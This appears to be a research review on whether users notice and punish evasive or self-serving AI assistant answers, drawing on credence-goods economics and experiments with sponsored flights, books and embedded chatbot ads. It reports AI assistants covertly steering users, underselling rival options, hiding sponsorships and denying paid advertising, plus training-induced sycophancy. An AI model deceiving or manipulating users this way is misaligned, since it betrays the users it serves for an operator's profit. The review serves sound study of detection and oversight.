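# Do users notice and punish evasive or self-serving answers from AI assistants?

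## What users would have to notice, and what they could do about it

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Much of what people want from them is advice. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which nearly half of all exchanges sought information or practical guidance. The company that runs an assistant and sets its instructions is called the operator. It may or may not have built the underlying model, the trained system that produces the text. Operators sell subscriptions, some sell advertising, and most want users to come back, so the best answer for the user is sometimes a poor one for the company.

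Suppose someone with $10,000 to save for a year asks an assistant which savings account to open (the banks and rates here are invented). A full answer names a small online bank that pays 4.5 percent, and adds two large banks that pay a little less, for people who want a branch. An evasive answer accurately describes the two large banks, compares their fees and recommends the one that pays 3.9 percent, but never mentions the online bank. A self-serving answer recommends a bank that pays the assistant's operator for every new customer. That bank offers 3.8 percent, a well-designed app and no monthly fee, and the assistant calls it an excellent choice for a careful saver.

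The last two answers could be entirely true. The saver opens the account and receives the promised interest, and nobody mentions the missing $60 or $70. To notice the omission, the saver would have to compare the answer with a complete one, which they never saw. Lange (2026) makes the same point about answers tuned to keep people engaged in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, a paper on what the developers of assistants owe their users. Each answer can look helpful on its own. A drift over months may be obvious in the developer's records of many conversations, but a user who reads one exchange at a time has little evidence of it.

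Wu and colleagues tested how readily models give answers like these. They had 23 models act as a flight-booking assistant, with a standing instruction, hidden from the customer, that suggested favouring certain airlines. The models had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Among the leading models, the rates ranged from 28 percent for Claude 4.5 Opus to 83 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast. In related tests, the models rarely lied about a flight's features, but they praised the sponsored option more warmly or didn't mention the sponsorship, so a customer who checked every sentence for truth would have caught little. The customers were scripted, so these experiments don't show whether people would notice. Newer models may behave differently.

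A follow-up paper, *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), shows how much the comparison matters. It repeated the flight test on ten open-source models and two of OpenAI's, adding short requests that a customer might make. The most effective request, a single line, cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in the open-source models and to zero in OpenAI's. But it helps only people who think to type it, and a table can show only the options the assistant already has.

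### Evasive answers, self-serving answers, mistakes and refusals

An evasive answer gives the user less than the assistant could have given and doesn't disclose this, whether by omission, vagueness or deliberately weaker work. A self-serving answer is shaped to benefit the assistant's maker, operator or advertiser, or to raise its approval rating, at the user's expense. Many answers are both. If the assistant left out the online bank because it pays no referral fee, the answer was evasive and also served the operator.

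OpenAI's rules for its models cover both evasive and self-serving answers. The October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how the models should behave, counts it as "lying by omission" when a model deliberately withholds information that would materially change what the user believes (OpenAI, 2025). It also forbids the models to pursue revenue for OpenAI. In its example, a user on the free plan who is short of money wants quick coding hints and help with emails, and asks about upgrading. The approved reply says that the free plan may well be enough, while the forbidden one tells the user to upgrade at once and lists the paid plan's attractions. OpenAI revised the spec in August 2026, but the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mostly concern other matters.

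An honest mistake can leave the saver just as badly off. The assistant may have had only last month's rates, or it may have misread a page. A single answer will seldom show whether the assistant was mistaken or self-serving, but a long run of answers might. Mistakes should sometimes favour the partner bank and sometimes its rivals, whereas self-serving answers favour the partner bank every time. An individual user rarely collects enough answers on one subject to see the pattern.

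An evasive answer is easier for users to miss than an open refusal. The Model Spec includes two replies to a user who asks for the story of Tiananmen Square, both of which OpenAI counts as violations. In one, the assistant says that the subject is outside its scope and suggests talking about something else. In the other, it writes three fluent paragraphs on the square's monuments, its national celebrations and its place in Chinese history, without mentioning the protests and massacre of 1989. A user who gets the refusal may be annoyed, but knows that the question is still open and can ask it elsewhere. A user who got the second reply and didn't know about those events would think that the question had been answered.

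Detection means that the user notices something wrong with the answer. Working out what the answer favoured or left out is a further, harder step. A saver may find the praise for the partner bank a little excessive and still not know that another bank pays 4.5 percent.

### Why receiving the answer is not enough to judge it

Economists studied this problem in car repair and medicine long before chatbots existed. They call a service a credence good if the buyer cannot judge its quality even after receiving it. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) attributes the problem to the expert knowing better than the customer what quality the customer needs. A survey of later work, *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020), uses a leaking car cooler to illustrate the ways a seller can exploit this gap in knowledge. A mechanic undertreats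 by changing only the gasket when the whole cooler has failed, overtreats by fitting a new cooler when a gasket would have been enough, and overcharges by fitting a gasket but billing for a cooler. The evasive savings answer resembles undertreatment, and pushing a paid plan on someone who needs the free one is overtreatment.

Financial advice from people is a similar case. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report an audit study in India by Anagol and colleagues, who sent people to ask insurance agents for advice on life insurance. The agents commonly recommended products that earned them more commission and did not meet the customer's needs. As few as 5 percent of recommendations were suitable. An AI assistant earns no commission, but its operator can, so the user is in much the same position as the insurance customer.

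How bad that position is depends on which of two definitions applies. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck et al. contrast buyers who don't know what they need but can see how much the purchase helped them with buyers who know what they want but can't see what they got or whether it helped. The saver is in the first group. The interest appears on the statement, and half an hour on a comparison site would reveal the shortfall, though the saver probably asked an assistant to avoid spending that time. Someone who asks for a careful check of a contract and gets a cursory one is in the second group, and may never find out because most contracts never reach a dispute.

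### Withholding by choice and withholding by training

An operator can make an assistant withhold information, most simply through a system message, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's question and that the user does not normally see. The Model Spec allows some instructions of this kind. In one of its examples, an assistant for a shop called Acme is told not to mention other shops, and OpenAI treats compliance as correct. Shoppers on Acme's own site can probably guess that the assistant has such an instruction, but people using a general assistant have less reason to suspect one. OpenAI makes a firmer promise to ChatGPT users. According to its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it will never use system messages to deliberately compromise objectivity in ChatGPT, and it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue.

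A company can also alter a finished model's answers to selected requests while the model is in use. Anthropic announced such changes in June 2026 for certain uses of its model Claude Fable. Forethought's essay *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that a company could target a very small group of users, or even one person, and that if the company kept quiet, outsiders would find it very hard to detect.

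Other withholding is unintended. Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, which shifts the model towards whatever scores well. People tend to rate agreement highly, and the result is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user instead of being accurate or offering useful criticism. Lange attributes this to the training method, separately from any pressure that the developer's business model adds. OpenAI acknowledges more generally that training can inadvertently teach a model to behave against the Model Spec, and says it treats such cases as serious bugs.

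Users cannot tell from an answer whether the company chose to withhold something or training produced the fault, but the difference matters for deterrence. A company that chose to withhold can stop tomorrow if the choice starts to hurt its business. If training produced the fault, pressure from users works only if it leads the company to look for the cause and retrain. A learned fault can also become a chosen one. According to Lange, relying on a poor measure of satisfaction is at first a matter of competence, but it can become disloyalty once the company knows the measure is failing and leaves it alone because correcting it would reduce engagement.

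### What users can do, and what the operator hears

A sanction is anything a user does that leaves the operator worse off. OpenAI openly relies on sanctions in its rules. The Model Spec gives wide latitude to developers, the businesses that build products on OpenAI's models, on the grounds that those who restrict their users too much will be "less competitive in an open market". That may be true of restrictions that users run into, but it is a much weaker assurance about omissions they never see.

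The easiest way for users to punish an answer is to press the thumbs-down button under it. The operator can then see which answer displeased someone, but learns almost nothing about why. The rating also reflects how the user felt while reading. A saver who likes an assistant's warm words about a partner bank may press thumbs-up, and if the operator uses those ratings in training, they reward self-serving answers instead of discouraging them.

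A complaint gives more information because the user says what seems wrong. Companies do read some complaints. OpenAI, for example, lists feedback forms and public criticism among the things that have changed its Model Spec. But some complaints report faults in answers that had none, and an operator that wants to dismiss an inconvenient complaint can always assume it is one of those. A complaint also may not reach the company that built the model if a different company operates the assistant, as when a customer complains to a shop about its chatbot.

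Press attention works differently, since one person with proof can inform everyone else. The operator learns from the coverage that outsiders have identified the practice, and that customers who hadn't noticed it now know about it. Regulators may also get involved. Wu and colleagues point out that hiding a sponsorship from users could violate American rules against deceptive advertising.

Cancelling a subscription directly costs the operator money, but it doesn't show why the user left. People also cancel because of price or because they have finished the project they needed help with, and unless the operator asks, it can't tell those cancellations from one over a slanted answer. Switching to a rival also shows that the customer still wants an assistant, but it is harder than it sounds. Lange observes that long-term users have invested in shared information, conversation history and personal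 settings, all of which tie them to the developer. Users who couldn't judge the old assistant's answers are also no better able to judge the new one's.

### When sanctions are large enough to deter

A simple condition ties these pieces together. Let g be what the operator gains from one evasive or self-serving answer. Let d be the chance that the user detects it, s the chance that a user who detects it acts, and L the cost of that action to the operator. Sanctions deter the answer only if

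g < d × s × L

The right-hand side is the expected cost of giving the answer. Suppose, using invented figures, that the answer earns the operator five cents (g = $0.05), and that a user who acts does so by leaving, which costs the operator $100 (L = $100). If one user in ten detects the fault and one in twenty of those leaves (d = 0.10, s = 0.05), the expected cost is $0.50, ten times the gain, so an operator that does the calculation will not give the answer. If the answer is equally bad for users but only one in a hundred detects the fault and one in fifty of those leaves (d = 0.01, s = 0.02), the expected cost falls to $0.02 and the answer is profitable. Over a million answers, the operator earns $50,000 and loses 200 customers worth $20,000, for a net gain of $30,000.

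Because the three terms multiply, a very small value for one can cancel out large values for the others. If hardly anyone notices, for example, it does not help that those who do are furious. A very large value can also make up for small ones, which is the best hope for deterrence where detection is rare. If exposure in the press would cost the operator $1 million, one exposure in every 20 million answers is enough to cancel a gain of five cents per answer.

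The condition generously assumes that the operator is a single calculating party with a fair idea of d, s and L. This fits a decision to favour a partner bank much better than it fits a habit picked up in training. The condition also ignores false alarms, in which users leave over a full answer. The operator is deterred only by the extra risk of losing users that a slanted answer brings. If users leave exactly as often over full answers as over slanted ones, the operator gains nothing by answering fully.

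For that reason the best evidence on d comes from controlled experiments in which the researchers planted the fault themselves and also asked people who received a clean answer whether anything seemed wrong. Evidence on s has to show whether people who have noticed a fault rate the answer down, complain, cancel or carry on as before. Records of what they did count for more than surveys of what they would do, since people can threaten to leave and then stay. Economists can also use laboratory markets to watch whether buyers abandon an expert who has cheated them. Evidence on L comes from companies' subscriber numbers, revenue and changes of policy after a public row. A company that drops a profitable practice within days of exposure has probably concluded that keeping it would cost more than it earned, though outsiders seldom learn how much more.

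## A shopping assistant that steers buyers towards sponsored books

In an experiment at Princeton University in January and February 2026, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested whether buyers notice when a shopping assistant favours certain products. They built an online bookshop with an AI assistant, told it in some versions to push certain books, and asked all 2,012 buyers whether they had noticed any bias. They registered their predictions and main analyses in advance, which left them less room to pick favourable results afterwards.

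### One shop in five versions

The shop's catalogue held 5,495 e-books from readers' lists of the best books of the 2010s and 2020s. Prices ran from $2.99 to $10 and averaged $7.40. The participants were all regular e-book readers living in the United States, and each had to choose one book to receive. In the chat versions, they described what they wanted, and the software fetched the five closest matches and randomly marked one as sponsored, though no publisher had paid. Someone who ignored the sponsorship would pick a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

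About 400 people used each version. One was an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. In the plain chat version, the assistant showed the sponsored book first but was not told to promote it. In the open-persuasion version, the assistant was told to push buyers strongly towards the sponsored book and never mention the sponsorship, so "open" refers to the hard sell, not to disclosure. In the labelled version, the assistant also pushed the sponsored books, but the shop warned buyers that the chatbot would promote some products and labelled those books "Sponsored". In the concealed version, the assistant was told to promote the book without arousing suspicion and to keep all its descriptions about the same length.

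After choosing a book, buyers could keep it or take $1 instead. The researchers then told them about the sponsorship, showed them which books were sponsored and let them decide again. Buyers had no reason to doubt that the choice was real. Because of logistical problems, the researchers later paid out the price of each book instead of sending it, but they learned of those problems only after collecting the data.

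On the search page, 22.4 percent of buyers chose a sponsored book, compared with 26.8 percent in the plain chat, a difference that could easily be chance. When the assistant was told to persuade buyers to choose sponsored books, the share rose to 61.2 percent if it did so openly and 40.7 percent if it concealed the persuasion.

The chat versions ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235B. Under open persuasion, the share of buyers choosing a sponsored book ranged from 47.6 percent with GPT-5.2 to 67.9 percent with Claude Opus 4.5, but each figure comes from only about 80 buyers, and no difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the open and concealed versions, the models' instructions included an assurance that participants had agreed to be deceived. An ordinary shop could not honestly give that assurance,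 so the models might be less willing to help it.

### Few buyers noticed, but most of those who did named the right books

In a survey after the shopping task, the researchers asked buyers whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Anyone who said yes then saw a list of all the books from their session and ticked the ones that the assistant seemed to favour. Each buyer's detection score is the share of ticked books that were sponsored, or zero if the buyer noticed no bias. For example, a buyer who ticked two books, one of them sponsored, scores 50 percent. The last column of the table gives the average score over all buyers in each version.

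| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Ticked books that were truly sponsored | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Plain chat | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Open persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

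Swissinfo quotes Salvi as saying that fewer than one in five participants noticed the persuasion. That fits the detection score of 17.9 percent, but 22.3 percent said they had noticed some bias.

Under open persuasion, detection failed mainly because buyers didn't notice the bias. If everyone who reported bias had ticked only sponsored books, the score would have risen from 17.9 to 22.3 percent. If everyone had noticed the bias and ticked as accurately as those who did notice, it would have reached 80 percent, though that is probably generous because the others might have been less accurate. The score is also lenient about identification, because a buyer who ticks one sponsored book and overlooks two others still gets full marks.

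About 11 percent of buyers reported bias on the search page and in the plain chat, where the system had not been told to persuade them. Most of these reports look like false alarms, because the books these buyers ticked were sponsored only 24 percent of the time on the search page and 38 percent in the plain chat, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing. Some buyers may still have noticed that certain books always came first. Compared with the plain chat, open persuasion raised the share of suspicious buyers by about 12 percentage points. Concealed persuasion raised it by only four points, which could be due to chance.

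An operator that only counted complaints could hardly have told the concealed version from the plain one. It would have learned more by asking people which books they suspected, since buyers in the concealed version identified the sponsored books far more accurately. But only 59 people in the concealed version and 43 in the plain version reported any bias, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

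These findings depend on one question asked after the chat. Some buyers may have had a passing doubt and forgotten it. Others may have recognized the enthusiasm as a sales pitch but not called it bias, because they expect a shop to promote its stock. The question could also have created suspicions that buyers didn't have while choosing.

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports a far higher detection rate under different conditions. In the study, 528 people in Britain chatted with a GPT-4 assistant about two Haruki Murakami novels and then made a hypothetical purchase. They were told beforehand that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others, and they could earn £2 for correctly answering whether it had tried to influence them and towards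 which book. About 61 percent detected the steering, and 96 percent of those named the right book.

Some of the difference must come from the warning and the reward. Some may also come from guessing, because every assistant in that experiment steered people, and nobody knows how many would have said that a neutral one did too. Werner and colleagues found that people who detected the steering were still significantly more likely to choose the book the assistant promoted. The effect seemed smaller for them than for people who hadn't noticed the steering, but the evidence for that difference is weak.

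It would be better to record suspicion as it arises. *AI Watchdog* (2026) sets out an experiment that measures whether users recognise a manipulative message during the conversation and, separately, whether it sways their decision. Each participant sees 28 messages from the assistant, ten of which contain scripted manipulation, so the experiment can also measure how often people wrongly suspect the other 18.

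### Praise for one book and caveats for the rest

To find out how the assistants sold the books, the researchers defined eleven categories of persuasive wording and had three other models label the descriptions in all 1,207 persuasion chats. A label counted only if all three models agreed. On a sample of 75 descriptions, these labels matched two human readers' judgments well, though less well for flat descriptions than for most other categories.

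Under open persuasion, the models used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often when describing sponsored books than when describing others. They were also more likely to tie sponsored books to the buyer's tastes (a gap of 65 points) and to make claims about the books' reception that the catalogue neither supported nor contradicted (43 points). Provable falsehoods were rare, with a gap of 3 points.

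Caveats and warnings, such as a remark that some readers found the pacing slow, were 55 points more common for the other four books than for the sponsored one. Flat descriptions were 42 points more common. The researchers give the example "A collection of cosmic horror short stories", which is accurate but gives no reason to read the book. The assistant wrote an average of 67 more words about the sponsored book than about its rivals.

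This underselling is both evasive and self-serving, since the assistant held back what it could have said about the other books to help the sponsor. But the buyer could still see those books beside the sponsored one and click on any of them. The saver in the earlier example didn't have that option, because the assistant never mentioned the best bank.

The researchers then compared chats within the same version of the shop and the same model to see which kinds of unequal treatment were associated with buyers choosing the sponsored book. Buyers were 20.9 percentage points more likely to choose it when the assistant gave a caveat for every rival book and none for the sponsored one than when it treated them equally. The difference was 18.9 points for flat descriptions of the rivals and 11.8 points for appeals to the buyer's tastes. Superlatives had no detectable link with the choice.

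Underselling may have predicted choices so well because a caveat gives a buyer comparing five books a reason to rule one out. The analysis can't show much about whether praise works, though, because the models praised the sponsored book in nearly every chat, which left hardly any chats without praise for comparison. Praise could have had a large effect that the analysis didn't detect.

Even the link with caveats may not be causal, because the models chose what to write during each conversation. Suppose a buyer asks for a short, funny novel, and the book randomly chosen for sponsorship is the only one of the five that fits. The assistant can then truthfully warn that the other four are long or grim, but the buyer would probably have chosen the sponsored book anyway. Such chats would produce the same statistical pattern even if the caveats persuaded nobody. The pattern also weakened when the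 researchers added measures of style, such as word count, to the same analysis. The estimates for caveats and flat descriptions fell to 14.2 and 17.0 points, and neither remained significant after correction for the number of tests. To establish whether caveats persuade buyers, researchers would have to assign them at random.

When the models had to hide their purpose, they used most of these tactics less. The gap in flat descriptions shrank from 42 points to 8, and the gap in caveats from 55 to 38. They still wrote 29 more words about the sponsored book, despite being told to keep the lengths similar. The researchers estimate that the change in tactics accounts for a little over half of open persuasion's 20.5-point advantage over concealed persuasion.

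These measurements don't show which cues made the minority suspicious, because the researchers measured what the models wrote and not what buyers noticed when they judged it. Buyers may have been reacting to the superlatives, the dismissive lines about the other books, or the fact that the favoured title kept coming first. Open persuasion raised more suspicion than concealed persuasion, but the two differed in too many ways to single out a cue. Finding out whether emphatic wording makes people trust an adviser more or less would require an experiment that changes only the wording.

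One possible defence against underselling is to make the assistant cover every option under the same headings, as the request for a comparison table did in *Just Ask for a Table*. But the models in that test were given only a mild hint to favour the sponsor, and a model told to sell hard might slant the table too.

### Satisfied buyers, and what changed once they knew

An operator relying on satisfaction ratings would have seen no sign of a problem. Buyers gave the plain assistant and the openly persuasive one the same average rating, 4.16 out of 5, which was higher than the search page's. Buyers' confidence that the book was a good fit also hardly differed between the five versions.

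| Version of the shop | Rating of the experience (1 to 5) | Kept the book instead of $1 | Kept it after learning of the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 3.85 | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Plain chat | 4.16 | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Open persuasion | 4.16 | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Labelled persuasion | 4.03 | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Concealed persuasion | 4.08 | 38.2% | 33.0% |

Buyers in the persuasion versions kept their books at least as often as the others, so steered buyers were no less attached to their books than anyone else. The researchers infer that the assistants had produced genuine conviction. That seems too strong, because more than 60 percent of buyers in every version accepted a single dollar in exchange for a book that typically cost about $7.

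The researchers had predicted that buyers would stand by their decisions after learning about the sponsorship. They were slightly wrong, as the share who kept the book fell by about 5 points in each of the three persuasion versions. Most people had already taken the dollar, so those 5 points were a larger fraction of the people who still had the book. Under open persuasion, about 152 of the 404 buyers had kept the book. After learning about the sponsorship, 26 of them, or about one in six, exchanged it for the dollar, even though a book is usually worth more. Five people switched the other way.

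Persuasion explains only part of this reaction. In the plain chat, where the assistant had promoted nothing, the share fell by 3.2 points, and the 2-point difference from open persuasion is too small to distinguish from chance. Some buyers may have disliked learning that a chat they took for neutral included sponsored products. On the search page, where people are used to advertising, the share fell by 1.2 points, which could be chance.

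The experiment provides only limited evidence about whether users punish self-serving assistants. The researchers told buyers which books were sponsored, whereas a real customer has at most a suspicion. Buyers could reject the book, which would hurt the sponsor, but they couldn't switch to a rival assistant or choose not to return. The experiment therefore shows that some people will undo a purchase when they learn how it came about, but not how many would stop using the assistant.

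Even so, the results can be used to estimate roughly when steering would be profitable. For every hundred buyers, open persuasion produced about 34 more sponsored choices than the plain chat and made about 12 more buyers suspicious. Suppose again, with invented figures, that one suspicious customer in twenty leaves and that each departure costs the operator $100. The added suspicion then costs $60, so steering is profitable if each extra sponsored sale brings in more than about $1.75. A commission could easily be that high on an airline ticket or a savings account, but rarely on a $7 book. The same rate of suspicion might therefore deter an operator from steering book buyers but not people buying flights.

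In this calculation, the operator makes less money by hiding the persuasion. The concealed version produced about 14 extra sponsored choices and four extra suspicious buyers per hundred. With a $5 commission, the operator would clear $50 per hundred customers with the concealed version and $110 with the hard sell. An operator that worried only about losing suspicious customers would choose the hard sell, but one that also feared a journalist or a regulator would have a reason to hide the persuasion.

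### What the "Sponsored" label changed

The label and the warning together helped buyers notice bias. Under labelled persuasion, 39.9 percent reported it, against 22.3 percent without the label, and the detection score nearly doubled. Their choices changed much less. Under labelled persuasion, 55.5 percent picked a sponsored book, 5.7 points lower than under open persuasion, a difference that could be due to chance.

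The label may still have had an effect. The confidence interval runs from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4, so the data fit a useful reduction as well as none. The comparison is also a little weaker than it looks, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two versions. They tested open persuasion in January and the labelled version in February, with new participants recruited in the same way.

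The researchers suspect that buyers noticed the label but didn't apply it to what the assistant was telling them. Learning about the experiment put buyers off their books just as much in the labelled version as in the unlabelled ones, which suggests they had learned little from the label. Inside Retail's *Has a chatbot slipped an ad into its response* reports a similar gap in another experiment, with 179 people, where half of those who received labelled advertisements said they had noticed no advertising language.

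The 60 percent who reported no bias in the labelled version may have seen the labels. The survey question was about bias, not labels, and someone who saw the word "Sponsored" may well have thought that the shop had been honest with them. Choosing a sponsored book wasn't a mistake either, because the books cost about the same, the sponsorship was random, and a buyer could reasonably decide that a book sounded good whoever was promoting it.

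Even with the label, the assistant was still instructed to sell the sponsored books, and in some chats the models presented the sponsorship as a mark of quality. The label did not reliably cancel out a tailored sales pitch, and a rule that requires only a label would still allow that pitch. The experiment had no version with a label and a neutral assistant, so it can't show how well labels work when the seller influences only product placement.

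### Dearer purchases and repeat visits

The low price of the books affects whether buyers notice the steering, as well as how much profit it brings. A buyer who ends up with the wrong $7 novel has lost little and has little reason to be on guard. People might compare more carefully when larger sums are involved, and a higher price is itself a visible clue. The sponsored flights that Wu and colleagues used cost nearly twice as much as the alternative, so a human customer who saw both fares would have had an obvious reason to question the recommendation. However, spending more does not always put people on guard. ProMarket describes an experiment in which shoppers who took advice from conversational AI tended to spend more without getting better products.

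The random choice of sponsored books probably made the steering easier to spot than in a real shop, because the assistant sometimes had to rave about a book that suited the buyer no better than the other four, or suited them worse. A real advertiser would pay to reach readers who already like that kind of book, so the assistant could recommend it more plausibly. The researchers expect such matching to make the persuasion even stronger. It would also make a slanted recommendation harder to tell from a good one, since a book that a company has paid to promote can still be the best choice for a particular reader.

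Finally, each buyer visited the shop only once, and the task typically took about 11 minutes. Over several months, a regular customer might notice that the assistant always praises one title and describes the rest without enthusiasm, or might come to trust it and stop checking. A regular customer would also have time to read the books, which buyers in the experiment did not, and a run of disappointing novels would be a reason to doubt the assistant.

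## A chatbot with advertisements written into its answers

Someone who asks an assistant for an exercise plan or a cover letter has less reason to expect a sales pitch than the buyers in the bookshop, who knew they were shopping. An advertisement inside the answer can therefore look like part of the help. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) at the University of Michigan tested a chatbot that put advertisements in its answers on people who didn't know the experiment was about advertising. A journal of the Association for Computing Machinery later published the work as *Ads That Talk Back*.

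### How the advertisements got into the answers

The chatbot looked like ChatGPT and ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, OpenAI models released in 2024 or earlier. The software assigned each user request to one of 576 topics, then randomly picked one of ten products listed under that topic, to imitate an auction among advertisers. It also had the model guess the user's age, interests and personality from the conversation. The software then gave the model this profile, along with the product's description and web address, and instructed the model to work the product subtly into the answer where relevant.

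Some of the advertisements were hard to object to, such as a recommendation for MyFitnessPal, a calorie-counting app, given to people who wanted a diet and exercise routine. Others were bizarre. In one participant's cover letter for a teaching job, the chatbot added a sentence about making classroom materials with Canva, a design service.

The 179 participants, all in the United States, spent about half an hour using a chatbot for three set tasks, one task of their own and some free use. For about a third of them the chatbot showed no advertisements, for a third it showed unlabelled advertisements, and for a third it showed labelled advertisements. The label was a small blue "Sponsored" link in the corner of each answer that contained an advertisement. Clicking it opened a window that listed the products and explained why the user was seeing them.

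The chatbot advertised the chosen product whenever it was even remotely relevant, averaging nearly eight mentions per conversation. A commercial operator would probably advertise less often, giving its users fewer chances to notice the advertising.

### Seeing the brand and missing the advertisement

The researchers first asked participants about the chatbot's general quality, then whether it had mentioned any products or brands, and only later whether it had been advertising. Between 67 and 88 percent of people in the four advertising groups (two versions, each with two models) had noticed products or brands, but fewer took them for advertisements. One participant who saw Coursera and LinkedIn "believed it must have mentioned those simply because they are popular". That was a sensible guess, because ordinary chatbots mention popular brands too, so people can notice a brand without detecting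 that an answer is self-serving.

Tang and colleagues report that 51.7 percent of the people who received the label noticed it, and that two clicked on it. The 2024 version of the paper gives nearly the same share but reports four clicks in one place and three in another. The figure that Inside Retail reported also comes from this experiment. Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, describe it as half of the participants missing the advertising language, but the survey question was about the "Sponsored" icon. Someone could overlook the icon and still recognise a sales pitch.

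Earlier research on generated search results had similarly found that a substantial number of people didn't notice brand or product placements in the answers when they weren't expecting them. Advertisements can still work when people miss them. Zhuang, Chen and Wan (2026), in *Monetizing the Conversation*, found that native advertisements, which are written to blend in with the surrounding text, left an implicit memory of the brand even though few people explicitly recognised them.

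The Michigan participants who noticed the advertising mostly mentioned repetition, irrelevance, or a difference from the chatbots they knew. One complained that the chatbot had brought up the same seafood company three times and asked whether it was a "spokesbot". Another found the advertising obvious because other chatbots didn't do it. Nearly all the participants had used ChatGPT, so they had an advertisement-free assistant to compare with. Users would lose that comparison if every popular assistant promoted products in its answers.

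Tang and Shin advise users to look for disclosure words, be wary of little-known brands, and watch for sudden changes in tone. The advice about brands would not have helped with well-known brands such as Coursera or LinkedIn. Asking the chatbot directly could make matters worse. One participant asked whether it was being paid to advertise, was told no, and later accused it of lying.

About 18 participants raised the advertising with the chatbot, many more than clicked on the disclosure label. Most wanted the ads to stop. GPT-4o tended to comply, while GPT-3.5 struggled to. An operator looking for complaints would therefore have found more in the conversations than in the clicks on the label.

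### Higher ratings before disclosure, condemnation afterwards

Before any mention of advertising in the survey, participants rated the chatbot's credibility, helpfulness, convincingness, relevance and neutrality. GPT-4o with unlabelled advertisements scored highest of the six groups on everything except neutrality. The labelled version scored lower than the unlabelled one across the questionnaire, but participants still rated it more helpful and credible than GPT-4o without advertisements.

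Part of the explanation seems to be that the links in the advertisements made the answers look better researched. Some participants mistook these links for references, and one said the chatbot "seemed to pull information from credible sources".

The answers with advertising were, if anything, slightly worse. Tang and colleagues ran a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, on six standard tests with and without the advertising instruction. Four scores barely changed, but the general knowledge score fell from 64.6 to 62.2 percent and the programming score from 30.8 to 28.2 percent. On a seventh test, in which GPT-4o judged the quality of conversations, the advertising version scored lower in every category.

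The preference for advertising didn't hold with GPT-3.5. Its product placements were clumsier, and one participant called the chatbot "more of a salesperson". People also viewed the products more negatively than with GPT-4o. Each group had only about 30 people, so the rankings could change in a larger experiment. If the difference between the models is real, it suggests that a current model would work in advertisements more smoothly than either.

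Opinions became more negative once the survey turned to advertising. Participants called the practice manipulative and intrusive, and some who discovered the label said they felt angry and tricked. Across all groups, 53 people worried about worse answers, 39 about biased recommendations and 26 about manipulation.

This reversal is less clear-cut than a before-and-after test would be, because nobody rated the same answers again after learning about the advertisements. Participants first judged a chatbot and then gave their opinion of a business practice. Drawbacks also came up often in the group that had seen no advertisements (58 percent, compared with 71 percent in the advertising groups), and with so few people that difference could be chance. Much of the hostility may therefore be a general dislike of advertising in chatbots that participants already had. On the other hand, the results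 exclude anyone who withdrew after learning of the deception, so the angriest participants may be missing.

The experiment also did not measure whether users punished the chatbot. Buyers in the bookshop could give up a book when they learned that it was sponsored, and some did, but the Michigan participants could only say what they thought. One participant's comment, "I would not use this chatbot", had no consequences for anyone.

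Even with these weaknesses, the timing of the ratings is a serious problem for any operator that relies on them, because users rate an answer before they know how it was written. If an operator tested the three GPT-4o versions on its customers and kept the one rated most helpful, it would choose the one with unlabelled advertisements. Labelling the advertisements honestly would lower the score, and removing them would lower it further, so both changes would look like mistakes. The data would include users' condemnation only if someone told them about the advertisements.

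An operator could measure how users would react to learning about the sponsorship by telling a random sample of them and asking them to rate the answer again. The drop in ratings would be a direct estimate of the displeasure that ordinary ratings miss, but an operator has no need to run the test unless it wants to know the result.

### What people accept when they compare two versions

Ratings of a single answer are a poor guide to advertising that the reader hasn't noticed. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by showing people two versions of an answer side by side and asking them directly about the advertisement. For each of 258 conversations, they made four versions of the answer, with a matching advertisement before it, early in it, late in it or after it, and kept the rest the same. Readers compared every pair of positions, both with and without a "Sponsored"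 marker. They said which version read more smoothly, which seemed more trustworthy and which they preferred overall, among other things, for a total of 18,576 judgments.

Readers tended to prefer positions where the advertisement was harder to notice. This is understandable because an advertisement at the top delays the answer, but an operator that followed these preferences without labelling the advertisement would end up hiding it. When a label showed that the passage was paid for, readers were more inclined to want it at the end of the response, outside the answer itself.

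The comparison had no version without advertisements, so it shows which placement people dislike least but not whether they accept advertising at all. It also gives little evidence of how people would react if an operator let a sponsor change the advice, because the advice was identical in every version. OpenAI has promised to keep ChatGPT's answers similarly separate from the advertisements it now runs there.

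Ai and colleagues also tested whether AI models could replace the human readers. Even the most consistent of eight leading models reversed about a quarter of its judgments when the order of the two versions was switched, so GPT-4o's low marks for the Michigan advertisements should be treated with some caution.

### When the operator's interest conflicts with the user's

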